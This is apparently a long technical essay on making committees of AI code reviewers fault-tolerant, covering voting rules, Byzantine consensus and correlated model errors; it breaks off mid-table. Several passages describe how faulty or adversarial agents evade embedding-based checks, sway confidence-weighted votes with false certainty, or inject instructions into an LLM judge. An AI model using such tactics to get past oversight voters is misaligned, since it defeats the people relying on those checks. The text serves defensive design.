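A committee of AI reviewers can have the same inputs and a common deadline. Reviewers that run on different models break the other two conditions by design, since each has its own weights and does its own calculations. Even copies of one model usually break the condition on operations, because a language model normally picks each word partly at random. Turning off the randomness helps, but rounding can still vary with how the server groups its requests.

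Language models can word the same correct answer in different ways, so an unusual output is weak evidence of a fault. deVadoss and Artzt suggest a shortcut in which modules first exchange hashes of their outputs and exchange the full outputs only if the hashes differ. With free text, this would almost never save any work, because two correct answers that differ by a comma have different hashes.

Approximate comparison accepts outputs that lie within a set distance of one another, called the agreement window. Suppose a car's planning modules each propose a speed. Fault-free modules differ by at most 1 km/h on a straight road, but by up to 8 km/h before a sharp bend. A window of 2 km/h therefore raises false alarms before sharp bends. Widening it to 10 km/h stops them, but on the straight road it also lets through a faulty module's proposal that is 9 km/h too high. A window that changes with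 the road needs a rule for recognising bends, and that rule can fail too.

Lala and Harper saw the same dilemma in aircraft, whose computers agree closely in level flight and drift apart in fast manoeuvres. They report that setting the thresholds was a considerable problem in developing the F-16 fighter. Davis (1987), in *An Analysis of Redundancy Management Algorithms for Asynchronous Fault Tolerant Control Systems*, tested five voting methods against six kinds of fault, such as a steady drift or a signal stuck at zero, and found none of the methods completely adequate.

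Windows also make it unclear which outputs agree. With a tolerance of 1, an output of 10 matches 11, and 11 matches 12, but 10 does not match 12. A voter that groups matching outputs can produce different groups depending on which output it processes first.

For text, a program can measure distance using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that point in similar directions when passages have similar meanings. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu and Ounis (2026) tested this on agents that judged claims against evidence. The attackers voted with the honest majority but gave corrupted reasons, which a 37-degree window was meant to exclude. One in ten honest agents lay more than 57 degrees from the centre of the honest group. The attacks typically lay 33 to 49 degrees away, and 90% of those designed to evade detection fell inside the window.

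A stricter output format fixed this. It cut the spread among honest agents to about a twentieth of what it had been, while the attacks deviated as much as before. Changing the window could not have helped, because honest agents had varied more than the attacks deviated. A simpler comparison of the words used also worked better than the embedding. When 5% of honest reasons raised a false alarm, the embedding caught at most 8% of attacks and the word comparison caught 38% to 80%. A builder who has trouble comparing free text should therefore tighten the format before looking for a better comparison model.

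### A fixed set of answers

The strictest format is a short list of permitted answers, like the committee's two, which a program can compare exactly. The module should choose directly from the list, so that no second model has to translate its prose into a vote.

A short list of possible answers also makes wrong modules more likely to agree. In *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987) point out that modules can agree without being correct, and their model of small answer sets accounts for this. Suppose three modules are each wrong 30% of the time, independently. With two possible answers, any two wrong modules must agree, so the majority is wrong 21.6% of the time. With a hundred equally likely wrong answers, two wrong modules seldom pick the same one, so the majority is wrong only about 0.3% of the time, and in another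 21% of cases there is no majority. The modules are no more accurate, but most of their joint errors now show up as disagreement, which the system can pass to a person.

The review committee can use this when it counts refusals. Three refusals that cite the same line are much stronger evidence of a fault than three that cite different lines. The committee can't check approvals this way, because every mistaken approval looks the same.

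Cut-offs can also make sound modules disagree when their results are almost identical. Suppose each reviewer computes a risk score from 0 to 100 and must refuse any change that scores 70 or more. If five sound reviewers reach 69.8, 69.9, 69.9, 70.1 and 70.2, three approve and two refuse. Similarly, if a car's modules use a cut-off of 30 metres, one that measures an obstacle at 29.9 metres could brake while another that measures 30.1 swerves.

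Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that nothing can guarantee that independently written programs reach the same result when they compare numbers of limited precision with a cut-off. A system may therefore fail to find a majority even though none of its programs is faulty. Rounding the numbers first only moves the cut-off. An agreement window, which counts final outputs as equal if they are close enough, doesn't help either, because one program may output "brake" and another "swerve".

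It is better to vote on the number before comparing it with the cut-off. The reviewers submit their scores, and the voter takes the middle one, 69.9, and applies the cut-off once. This requires all modules to compute the same intermediate quantity, which limits how differently they can work. Where that is too restrictive, the committee can send every change with a middle score between 65 and 75 to a person. A score just on the wrong side of either edge of that band causes only an unnecessary review or a clear-cut decision that a person would probably have made anyway.

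### How far one module can move the result

When the outputs are numbers, the counting rule decides how much damage a single module can do. Take four modules that output 10, 11, 12 and 1,000. The mean is

(10 + 11 + 12 + 1,000) / 4 = 258.25,

which is nowhere near any of the sound outputs. The median, halfway between the two middle values, is 11.5. If the faulty module had sent −1,000, the mean would have been −241.75 and the median 10.5. Whatever it sends, the median stays between 10.5 and 11.5.

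A faulty module that knows the other outputs can also choose the mean exactly. If the other three outputs are 10, 11 and 12, it can make the mean m by sending 4m − 33. For a mean of 50 it sends 167, since (10 + 11 + 12 + 167) / 4 = 50. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved this in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) for any weighted sum in which every participant's weight is nonzero. They studied computers that train a model together by each sending a proposed adjustment to a central server, which combines them. To produce a chosen result, a faulty participant with weight w subtracts everyone else's weighted contributions from that result, divides by w, and sends the answer. Reducing its weight to 1% therefore gives no protection, because it can send a larger number.

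Keeping the outputs sealed prevents such precise steering, but a module that outputs 1,000 still ruins the mean. Limiting the permitted values is more effective. If the voter rejects anything outside 0 to 20, one module in four can shift the mean by at most 5. A yes-or-no vote has such a limit built in, so one reviewer in five can never add more than one approval.

Blanchard and colleagues note that the median of more than 2f numbers always lies between values from correct participants, but this doesn't guarantee that the median is a good estimate. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example from training, where each number is a gradient that the server uses to decide which way to adjust the model. Three gradients are correct (−0.1, 0.1 and 0.3) and two are faulty (−4 and −2). The correct mean is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1, which came from a correct participant yet moves the model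 the wrong way. A median works well only if the correct outputs differ by much less than an error that matters.

The mean and the median can also produce an answer that no module proposed. If two modules steer 20 degrees left around an obstacle and two steer 20 degrees right, either rule sends the car straight toward it. When averaging two good answers can give a bad one, the voter has to choose one complete proposal.

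Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding participants can defeat a rule that chooses the proposal with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. Suppose five sound modules output 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13. One faulty module sends 1,000, which pulls the mean far from the sound outputs, and a second faulty module sends 176, which is almost exactly the new mean. The rule chooses 176 because the proposal with the smallest sum is always the one nearest the mean.

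Their own rule, Krum, ignores distant proposals. It scores each proposal by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then picks the proposal with the lowest score. Here n is 7 and f is 2, so each score uses three neighbours. The outputs 10, 11 and 12 each score 6, while 176 scores more than 80,000. Krum needs more than 2f + 2 participants, which means at least five to tolerate one fault and seven to tolerate two. It can still fail if the faulty proposals stay close to the sound ones. *Fall of Empires* describes conditions under which attackers can get Krum to select a small, reversed copy of the average correct gradient.

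Rules for counting votes on categories can also give faulty modules extra influence, particularly through how they break ties. Xu and Ounis found this problem in their own protocol, which has ten agents, of which two may be faulty, and accepts a verdict with five votes. On one claim, five honest agents found the evidence insufficient and three found that it supported the claim. Both faulty agents voted "support", and the published rule broke the five-to-five tie in favour of that verdict. The protocol therefore certified a verdict that only a minority of the honest agents had reached.

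Xu and Ounis fixed this by requiring a lead of at least one vote. That rules out ties, but two faulty agents can still reverse a narrow result. If the honest agents had split four for "insufficient", three for "support" and one for "refute", the two faulty votes would have made "support" win by five to four. Xu and Ounis prove that only a lead larger than f guarantees that the winner was also ahead among the honest agents. The quorum rule for Byzantine faults requires seven votes out of ten, which would have prevented both cases.

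### Votes weighted by confidence

Equal votes seem wasteful when some modules know more than others, so several recent schemes give confident modules more weight. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one called CP-WBFT. Each agent first adopts the answer of any connected agent that is more confident than itself. The system then picks the answer with the highest average confidence and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

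Zheng and colleagues measured a model's confidence either by asking it to state a number between 0 and 1 or by training a small classifier to estimate from the model's internal activity whether its answer was right. With six of seven agents labelled Byzantine, the version using the classifier chose the right answer every time on both mathematics and safety questions. The version using stated confidence did well on mathematics but was right on only 20% to 40% of the safety questions.

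Surviving six faults out of seven would far exceed the classical limit, but these agents were not Byzantine in the usual sense. They were weaker models that answered as well as they could and did not misreport their confidence. Zheng and colleagues chose the ten questions in each test because the stronger model tended to get them right and the weaker one wrong. The experiment therefore shows that a confidence measure can pick out the better model on such questions, but it is little evidence of how the measure would perform against an attacker.

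An attacker can sway the other agents by claiming to be certain. Suppose six sound agents give the right answer with a confidence of 0.95, and one faulty agent gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 1.0. If all seven can see one another, the six adopt the wrong answer in the first step, and all seven then vote for it.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran this attack in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*. One liar among seven fully connected agents cut the strong agents' accuracy on a mathematics competition from 78% to zero. Better models did not help in another test, where four agents running GPT-5.6-sol answered every question correctly on their own but were right 10% of the time after CP-WBFT combined them with three liars.

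Lee and colleagues propose an alternative in which each agent ignores stated confidence and scores the others' answers itself. The agent discards up to a fixed number of answers that it scores below its own, then revises its answer based on the rest. This kept the GPT-5.6-sol agents at 93%.

That is a great improvement on 10%, but a plain majority vote on the opening answers would have scored 100%, because the four sound agents were right on every question and outnumbered the three liars, who were always wrong. The vote would also have needed only seven model calls per question, compared with 91 for six rounds of scoring and revising. When agents score one another's answers, a faulty agent's text also enters every other agent's context. Lee and colleagues tried only one kind of attack, in which the liars repeated a weak model's answers, and they acknowledge that an overconfident agent may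 discard correct answers.

Weights that come from outside the modules are harder to fake. *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) proposes weights based on the quality of a model's responses and on how much the network trusts it. The review committee could base each reviewer's weight on how often people later had to reverse changes it approved. An attacker can still have a compromised reviewer behave well until it has earned a large weight.

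Weighting the votes also changes how many faults the system survives. Suppose one trusted reviewer has three votes, the other four have one each, and a change needs four of the seven. If the trusted reviewer is compromised, a bad change needs only one more approval. When each of the others wrongly approves 10% of bad changes, independently, 34% of bad changes get through, compared with 5% with equal votes. A builder who uses weights should at least check that the f heaviest modules together fall short of the threshold. Equal votes are the safer default unless the company has good evidence that some reviewers are much better than others.

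### A small voter

A faulty voter can get every decision wrong, however good the modules are. arc42's *n version redundancy*, a guide for software architects, concludes that the voter must stay simple and that someone must verify it separately. For the review committee, a short program is enough:

1. Read one ballot from each reviewer's slot and check its signature.
2. Reject a ballot if it names a different change or evidence package, or contains anything except a permitted answer.
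3. At the deadline, treat every missing or rejected ballot as a refusal.
4. Release the change if there are at least three approvals. Otherwise hold it.

Each reviewer can approve, refuse or fail to cast a valid ballot, so five reviewers can produce 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A test can quickly check all of them, which would be impossible if the voter read free text.

The voter needs its own machine and an account that no reviewer can use. People, rather than the committee, should approve changes to its code. If the committee could approve them, three mistaken votes could lower the threshold for every later decision.

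### A replicated voter

Even a correct program fails if its machine crashes or an attacker takes the machine over. The company can run the voter on several machines, but they then have to agree on which ballots arrived in time. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes the best-known protocol for this. It keeps 3f + 1 copies of a program, called replicas, in the same state as long as no more than f are faulty. One replica, the primary, proposes the order of requests, and the others are backups.

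With four replicas and one possible fault, a reviewer's ballot goes through these steps:

1. **Request.** The reviewer sends its signed ballot to the primary.
2. **Pre-prepare.** The primary gives the ballot a sequence number and sends the number and the ballot's hash to the backups. A backup accepts them only if the signatures are correct and it has not already accepted a different ballot under that number.
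3. **Prepare.** Each backup that accepts tells all the other replicas. A replica is prepared once it has the ballot, the primary's proposal and matching messages from two backups, possibly including itself. Two working replicas cannot now be prepared for different ballots under the same number.
4. **Commit.** Each prepared replica tells all the others. Once a replica has three matching commit messages, including its own, it records the ballot, after all ballots with lower numbers.
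5. **Reply.** Each replica reports the result. The recipient accepts a result when two replicas report the same one, since at most one of them can be faulty.

The prepare step fixes the order only while the same primary is in charge, and the commit step preserves that order when the primary changes. If a request goes unanswered, the sender broadcasts it to all replicas, which pass it to the primary. If the primary still does nothing, the backups replace it with the next replica in line. A faulty primary can therefore delay a ballot but not suppress it permanently.

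Network delays can stall the protocol, but they can't make working replicas disagree. Castro and Liskov used the protocol to run a file service that was only 3% slower than the ordinary unreplicated version. The guarantee depends on replicas failing independently, so to defend against an attacker, Castro and Liskov recommend that the replicas have different code, operating systems, passwords and administrators.

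The replicas must also be deterministic, so that the same requests in the same order always produce the same result. The machines in a replicated voter must not each use their own clock to decide whether the deadline has passed, because two clocks may differ by a fraction of a second and a vote may arrive in between. Instead, a timer should send a "close the ballot" request, which receives a sequence number like any other request. If a faulty timer closes the ballot early, missing votes count as refusals and the change is delayed.

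The protocol does not keep data secret, since one faulty replica can leak everything it stores. If reviewers must not see each other's votes, they should use the commit-reveal scheme and submit hashes of their votes before the votes themselves.

deVadoss and Artzt adapt the protocol by making the AI modules themselves the replicas. One module proposes an output, and the others exchange prepare and commit messages about it. This changes what the messages mean. In the original, a backup's prepare message confirms that it accepts a request under a certain number, and the backup does not judge whether the request is wise. If AI modules follow the same rule, a faulty primary can propose a dangerous action to everyone consistently, and the sound modules will faithfully agree on it. If they first judge the action, their messages become votes, and the result is only as good as those judgements. It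 is cleaner to let the models cast ballots and to use the protocol for the small programs that count them.

### An interlock that only a majority can change

The result of the count still has to reach whatever carries it out. In Lala and Harper's flight computers, an interlock controlled by the majority keeps a failed computer from turning its own outputs back on. Several inputs drive each actuator, so a majority of them can move it to the correct position even when one is stuck at its maximum.

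A software company can get much of this protection with signatures. Each reviewer signs its approval together with the hash of the exact change, and every production server installs a change only if it has three valid signatures. The voter then only collects signatures, so an attacker who takes it over can block a good change but cannot release a bad one. A faulty check on one server affects only that server.

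Small programs outside the models should hold the signing keys, so that no input can make a reviewer reveal its key. A threshold signature scheme can simplify the check further. It splits one key into five shares, and any three are enough to produce a valid signature, but two are not.

The servers should count approvals and never rely on the absence of a refusal, because a compromised voter can hide a refusal. If a change to the payment code needs unanimity, the servers should require five signed approvals.

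### A language model as judge

Some outputs are too varied for a program to count, such as five written answers to a legal question. Designers often have another language model judge which is best. A faulty module can then do more than cast one vote. It can claim that the other answers rely on a repealed law, or include an instruction to the judge, and if the judge accepts the claim or follows the instruction, that module's answer outweighs the other four. deVadoss and Artzt see the same difficulty in using one layer of models to oversee another, since the overseers have to resist manipulation by the models they oversee.

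The judge can do less harm if it only decides whether two answers mean the same thing, and a program does the counting. The program should present each pair in a fresh context. If one of five answers is faulty, it appears in four of the ten pairs. The other six pairs contain only sound answers, so the faulty module's text cannot influence how the judge compares them. If the judge finds that the four sound answers match, they form a majority regardless of what the faulty module wrote.

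A faulty module can still get the judge to accept its answer as matching the others, and the program might then pick that answer to represent the group. Using several judges that run on different models would make this harder, but each judge would need ten calls. In the review committee, a judge could compare the reasons for refusals and hold a change for a person to review, but it should not be able to release a change.

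## Finding out how often modules fail together

Even perfectly isolated reviewers can make the same mistake, because many causes of shared mistakes are in place before the reviewers start running. Their developers trained them on much of the same public code, and one reviewer's model may be derived from another's. The company gives them all the same instructions and testing tools. Some flaws are also hard for any reviewer to spot.

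Lala and Harper listed causes of common-mode failure in flight computers, ranging from lightning and salt water to mistakes in a specification. They knew of no theory that covered all these causes, and wrote that models for predicting how often such failures occur either did not exist or were too immature to use. A builder therefore has to measure how often modules fail together.

### A floor under the error rate

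Take three modules that are each wrong 10% of the time. Suppose 3 of those 10 percentage points come from one shared cause, such as an outdated manual that misleads all three together. In the other 97% of cases, each module errs independently with probability 0.07 / 0.97, or about 7.2%. The majority is then wrong with probability

0.03 + 0.97 × (3 × 0.072² − 2 × 0.072³) ≈ 0.044,

or 4.4%, compared with 2.8% if all the errors were independent. The gap grows as the company adds modules:

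| Modules | Majority wrong, all errors independent | Majority wrong, 3 points from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 3.02% |

Adding more copies cannot bring the error rate below 3%, because every copy reads the same manual. Correcting the manual would reduce errors more than adding six modules. The three original modules would then each be wrong 7.2% of the time, and their majority would be wrong 1.5% of the time.

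### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a voter compares the results. Engineers once hoped that versions developed separately would not contain the same mistakes. In the best-known test of that hope, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students write 27 versions of one program, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

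The students had instructions not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs. They compared all 241 results per input with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

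The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about seven inputs in 10,000. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. Three or more failed together 704 times, when less than one such failure would be expected in the million tests. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

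Shared teaching does not explain the shared faults, since they affected programs from both universities. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times, when about two joint failures would be expected if their failures were independent. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

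Voting still helped, since a majority of three programs failed on about four inputs in 100,000 on average, roughly a seventeenth of the rate for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have cut the rate about 600-fold. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) add in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to the reliability of a particular group.

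### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avižienis, who had championed N-version programming and later led work on the fault taxonomy, objected to the experiment, as did former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They called the programming process casual, the tests too few and the problem too small to allow different solutions. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and pointed to their own study of six programs at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which had found few identical faults.

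Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA study had counted faults but never tested whether failures were independent. The UCLA study's 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less freedom than the six-page specification in the 1986 experiment. Knight and Leveson's strongest evidence was a NASA study that ran 20 programs, written with a method close to UCLA's, on 921,000 inputs. The NASA team, which included Kelly, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

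Counting identical faults can miss modules that fail together because of different faults. Knight and Leveson found that seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in different parts of the programs, caused failures on the same inputs. Two AI reviewers may likewise approve the same bad change for different reasons. A company that reads their explanations and finds no common error could wrongly conclude that they fail independently.

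Joseph raised a better objection. A voting system gives a wrong answer only if the wrong outputs match, but Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever a majority of programs were wrong. They replied that a system with no answer has failed too. That is a fair standard for an aircraft, but a software company can ask a person to decide when the programs deadlock. The distinction therefore matters when an answer can take many values, but not in approve-or-refuse votes, where wrong votes always match.

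Knight and Leveson claimed only that the versions of their program did not fail independently, and did not say that nobody should use several versions. Whether to do so has become a practical question again. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cheap code from language models has led people to experiment with many versions of a program written to one specification.

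### Why separate work does not give independent failures

In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee proposed an explanation that requires no contact between programmers and no common teacher. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini set it out step by step. Call the difficulty of an input the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two separately written programs fail on one particular input independently, so the chance that both fail there is the difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

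(average difficulty)² + variance of the difficulty.

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose a reviewer errs on 2% of ordinary changes and 82% of tricky ones, and one change in ten is tricky. The reviewer is wrong 10% of the time overall. Two such reviewers would both be wrong 1% of the time if their errors were independent, but the variance in error rate between ordinary and tricky changes adds 5.8 points, so they are both wrong 6.8% of the time. A majority of three is wrong 9.3% of the time, hardly better than one reviewer.

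Reviewers can fail together much less often if they have difficulty with different inputs. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs deliberately built by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance then becomes a covariance, which is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Suppose one reviewer errs on 82% of login flaws and another on 82% of timing flaws, that each kind makes up a tenth of all changes, and that each reviewer errs on 2% of everything else. Each is still wrong 10% of the time, but they are wrong together only 0.36% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

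Littlewood and colleagues doubt that a builder could justify assuming such luck in a real project. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from the Knight and Leveson data. The correlation was negative for another experiment, but that case was rather contrived. In practice, deliberate differences between modules should usually make them fail together less often, but someone has to check whether they did.

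How much the differences help also depends on the voting rule. Littlewood and Miller's firmest results concern systems that need only one correct module. The committee works this way when it reviews payment code, because approval must be unanimous and a single refusal stops a bad change. Under this rule, if five reviewers run on three equally good base models, splitting them two, two and one is better than three, one and one.

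Majority voting has no such guarantee. Suppose there are three kinds of tricky change, each making up 5% of all changes. Reviewer A always misjudges the first and second kinds, B the second and third, and C the first and third. Each reviewer is wrong on 10% of changes, but every tricky change gets two wrong votes, so the majority is wrong on 15%. Three copies of A would be wrong on only 10%.

### How similar the mistakes of language models are

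In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. They compared every pair of models on each of two public leaderboards. Among the 71 models on Helm, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among the 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

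Different company names are weak evidence that two models differ. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A company that bought one reviewer from each vendor would in effect have two copies of the same reviewer.

More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. On Helm, when two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the share of their joint errors on which they agreed was about 13 percentage points higher than for an average pair. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They compared each model only with models of similar ability from other developers, and adjusted for the agreement that high accuracy produces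 by itself.

Better models can make a committee safer even if they share more of their errors. Two reviewers that each err on 10% of changes and share 30% of their errors are wrong together on 3% of changes. If better models err on only 2% of changes but share 80% of their errors, they are wrong together on 1.6%. Joint failures nearly halve, but the second reviewer catches only 20% of the first one's mistakes instead of 70%. Both studies used models that are now old, and multiple-choice questions are a limited guide to code review.

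More recent work also finds that models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Shared errors only partly explain the vote's lower score, since it also gave weak models the same weight as strong ones. He and Yu report that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that polling models for the truth can fail to beat a single sample and can amplify misconceptions the models share. They also report that Turkmen and colleagues found that the benefit of a majority vote levels off when errors are correlated.

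Even a unanimous vote can be wrong quite often. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026), when three agents agreed from the start on a question from one medical exam set, their answer was wrong 6% to 19% of the time, depending on the model. Agreement they reached by consulting one another was even less reliable. A company that has a person review only split votes would miss all of these errors.

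Anthropic found that copies of one model can behave alike in open-ended work. When 30 agents came online together to build a game, 18 gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". None of these choices was an error, and Anthropic expects agents with more varied backgrounds to behave less alike. But if copies choose the same name when almost any name is possible, they can easily cast the same wrong vote when there are only two options.

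### What makes modules differ

The cheapest way to get another vote is to ask the same model again. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) measured how closely repeated answers to one question resemble each other, and found correlations between 0.53 and 0.97. It gives a formula for how many independent votes N correlated ones are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation. Five samples are then worth between 1.0 and 1.6 votes. At the low end of the range, even a thousand samples would be worth less than two.

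Repeated samples match Eckhardt and Lee's model closely, because the samples are independent for any one question but some questions are harder than others. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that the share of wrong consensus, where at least half the samples give the same wrong answer, was 42% to 60% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A calculation that treated all questions as equally hard predicted 0.6% or less in three of four cases and 8.8% in the fourth.

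Changing the prompt or the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, seems to help little. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues in which neither change made a model's output more varied. That study covered variety in general, including in generated code, so a prompt that directs a reviewer to a particular kind of flaw could still be worth testing.

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on 6.6 percentage points more of their joint errors, and models with the same base architecture on 7.6 points more. An average pair that differed in both still agreed on about 40% of joint errors, three times the rate expected by chance. Switching both company and architecture therefore removes only about a third of the excess agreement. These are statistical associations, so a particular switch may do more or less. Goel and colleagues'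 preliminary analysis suggests that even Mamba, whose design is quite unlike most language models', may not be different enough.

A builder can also vary the input. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ammann and Knight slightly changed inputs on which the programs from the 1986 experiment had failed. The chance that a program failed again ranged from zero to 99%, depending on the fault. A commercial system with two copies of the same software survived 82% of software failures because the two computers were doing slightly different things. The review committee could give its reviewers the files in different orders, which would take almost no effort to try.

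| What differs between modules | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Only the random sampling | Five votes worth 1.0 to 1.6 (*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*) |
| Prompt or temperature | No reduction in sameness (Wu and colleagues) |
| Company | 2 to 7 points less agreement on joint errors (Kim and colleagues) |
| Base architecture | 8 points less agreement on joint errors (Kim and colleagues) |
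| Small changes to the input | Same failure recurs 0% to 99% of the time, in conventional programs (Littlewood and colleagues) |

The mistakes of a simple rule-based module should differ most from those of the other modules, because no training data shaped them. Such a module might refuse any change that puts a password in the code or alters the login page without a new test. Kim et al. and Goel et al. compared only language models, so their figures do not show how large the benefit is. A rule-based module also misses most flaws, so it is a poor choice for an equal vote in a majority. It is more useful as a separate check that can send a change to a person without the other modules' agreement. If it catches 30% of the bad changes that a majority of reviewers approves, 30% fewer get through, though there will be some extra false alarms.

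Choosing a weak module for variety can make joint failures more common. Suppose a system needs only one of two reviewers to notice a bad change. Two copies of a strong model each miss 4% of bad changes, and 1% of bad changes get past both. Replacing one copy with a model that misses 30% would raise the share that gets past both to 1.2%, even if its errors were independent of the strong model's.

### The Space Shuttle and the Boeing 777

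The Space Shuttle had a fifth computer with the same hardware as its four main ones but different software, which could continue the ascent or bring the crew home. The designers did not give this computer a vote. According to Lala and Harper, the crew could manually switch control of the sensors, actuators and displays to it. If it had been an ordinary fifth voter, four computers with the same bug would have outvoted it.

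The review committee has the same problem if four reviewers run on one base model and the fifth on another. Only the fifth is likely to catch a mistake the other four share, but a majority vote would overrule it. A better rule is to send a person any change the fifth reviewer rejects. The Shuttle's designers also required that the backup not make the main system less reliable or add to the crew's training. For the committee, that means the fifth reviewer should not raise so many false alarms that people start to ignore it.

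Boeing first planned to use 12 processors of three types in the flight computers of its 777 airliner, with a different programming language for each type. Lala and Harper report that by 1994 the plan had been cut to nine processors, still of three types (from Motorola, Intel and AMD), with all the software in one language. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against writing several versions of the software because it would have had to restrict communication between software engineers and system engineers, which it relied on to catch errors in the requirements. Airbus did use diverse software in its A320, although the aircraft's certification did not depend on it.

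Boeing's reason also applies to AI. A company that keeps the developers of its reviewers apart may prevent some shared mistakes but may also leave a mistake in the common instructions undiscovered. If the release policy omits customer data, five very different reviewers can all apply the flawed policy correctly.

Lala and Harper proposed three layers of defence instead of relying on diversity alone: avoid common faults during design, remove them through testing, and recover from the rest during operation. They reasoned that if each layer stopped 99% of the faults that reached it, only about one in a million would get past all three. They admitted that this analysis was not rigorous. It also assumes that the layers fail independently, but the same obscure flaw could escape designers, testers and recovery code.

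### Measuring overlap on the committee's own work

Results from public leaderboards can help a company decide which models to try, but they do not show how often those models approve the same bad code. The company has to test them on its own changes:

1. Collect changes whose right answer is known from outside the committee. Good sources are changes that people later had to reverse, and flaws that engineers plant on purpose. Recent examples are best, because a model may have seen older ones in training.
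2. Run every reviewer on every change, with the prompts, tools and time limits of normal use. Record each sealed vote before the voter combines them.
3. Separate the bad changes from the good. On bad changes, count approvals, which are false endorsements. On good changes, count refusals.
4. For each bad change, write down how many reviewers approved it. Then tabulate how often that number was zero, one, two and so on up to five.
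5. Repeat the table for each important kind of flaw, such as login, payment and timing.
6. Run the test again whenever a model, prompt or tool changes.

Measuring how often reviewers fail together requires right answers that don't come from the reviewers' own agreement. Knight and Leveson criticised earlier experiments for treating an output as correct when two versions agreed on it, which hides the errors they share. Getting the answers from a separate language model is also risky. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. Even a careful test leaves out flaws that nobody has found, so reviewers probably fail together more often than the test shows.

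Ruling out rare joint failures takes many trials. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate of at most one in a thousand requires about 4,600 trials without a failure, and a rate of at most one in a hundred requires about 460. A company that has tested 50 bad changes and seen no wrong majority has therefore learned little about rare joint failures.

Live votes can warn that modules are failing together, even when the correct answers are unknown. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) recommends recording how votes are distributed and how often they split. In its simulations, correlated advisers disagree less than independent ones. Five independent reviewers that are each wrong 10% of the time should split on 41% of changes. If they split on only 15%, either they are more accurate than the company thinks or they are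 often wrong together.

For a pair of reviewers, Goel and colleagues offer a measure called CAPA, which runs from −1 to 1:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A score of zero means the pair agrees as often as two independent models of the same accuracy would, and a higher score means their mistakes overlap more. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, but for approve-or-refuse votes, the votes are enough. Two reviewers that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of changes by chance. If they agree on 91%, the score is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of changes instead of 1%.

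Such scores help find near-duplicates, but they do not measure how often many modules fail at once. Suppose three hypothetical committees of five reviewers are each tested on the same 1,000 bad changes. In every committee, each reviewer wrongly approves 100 changes, and each pair of reviewers has 24 of these errors in common.

| Reviewers that approved the bad change | Committee A | Committee B | Committee C |
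|---|---|---|---|
| None | 740 | 596 | 660 |
| One | 20 | 380 | 260 |
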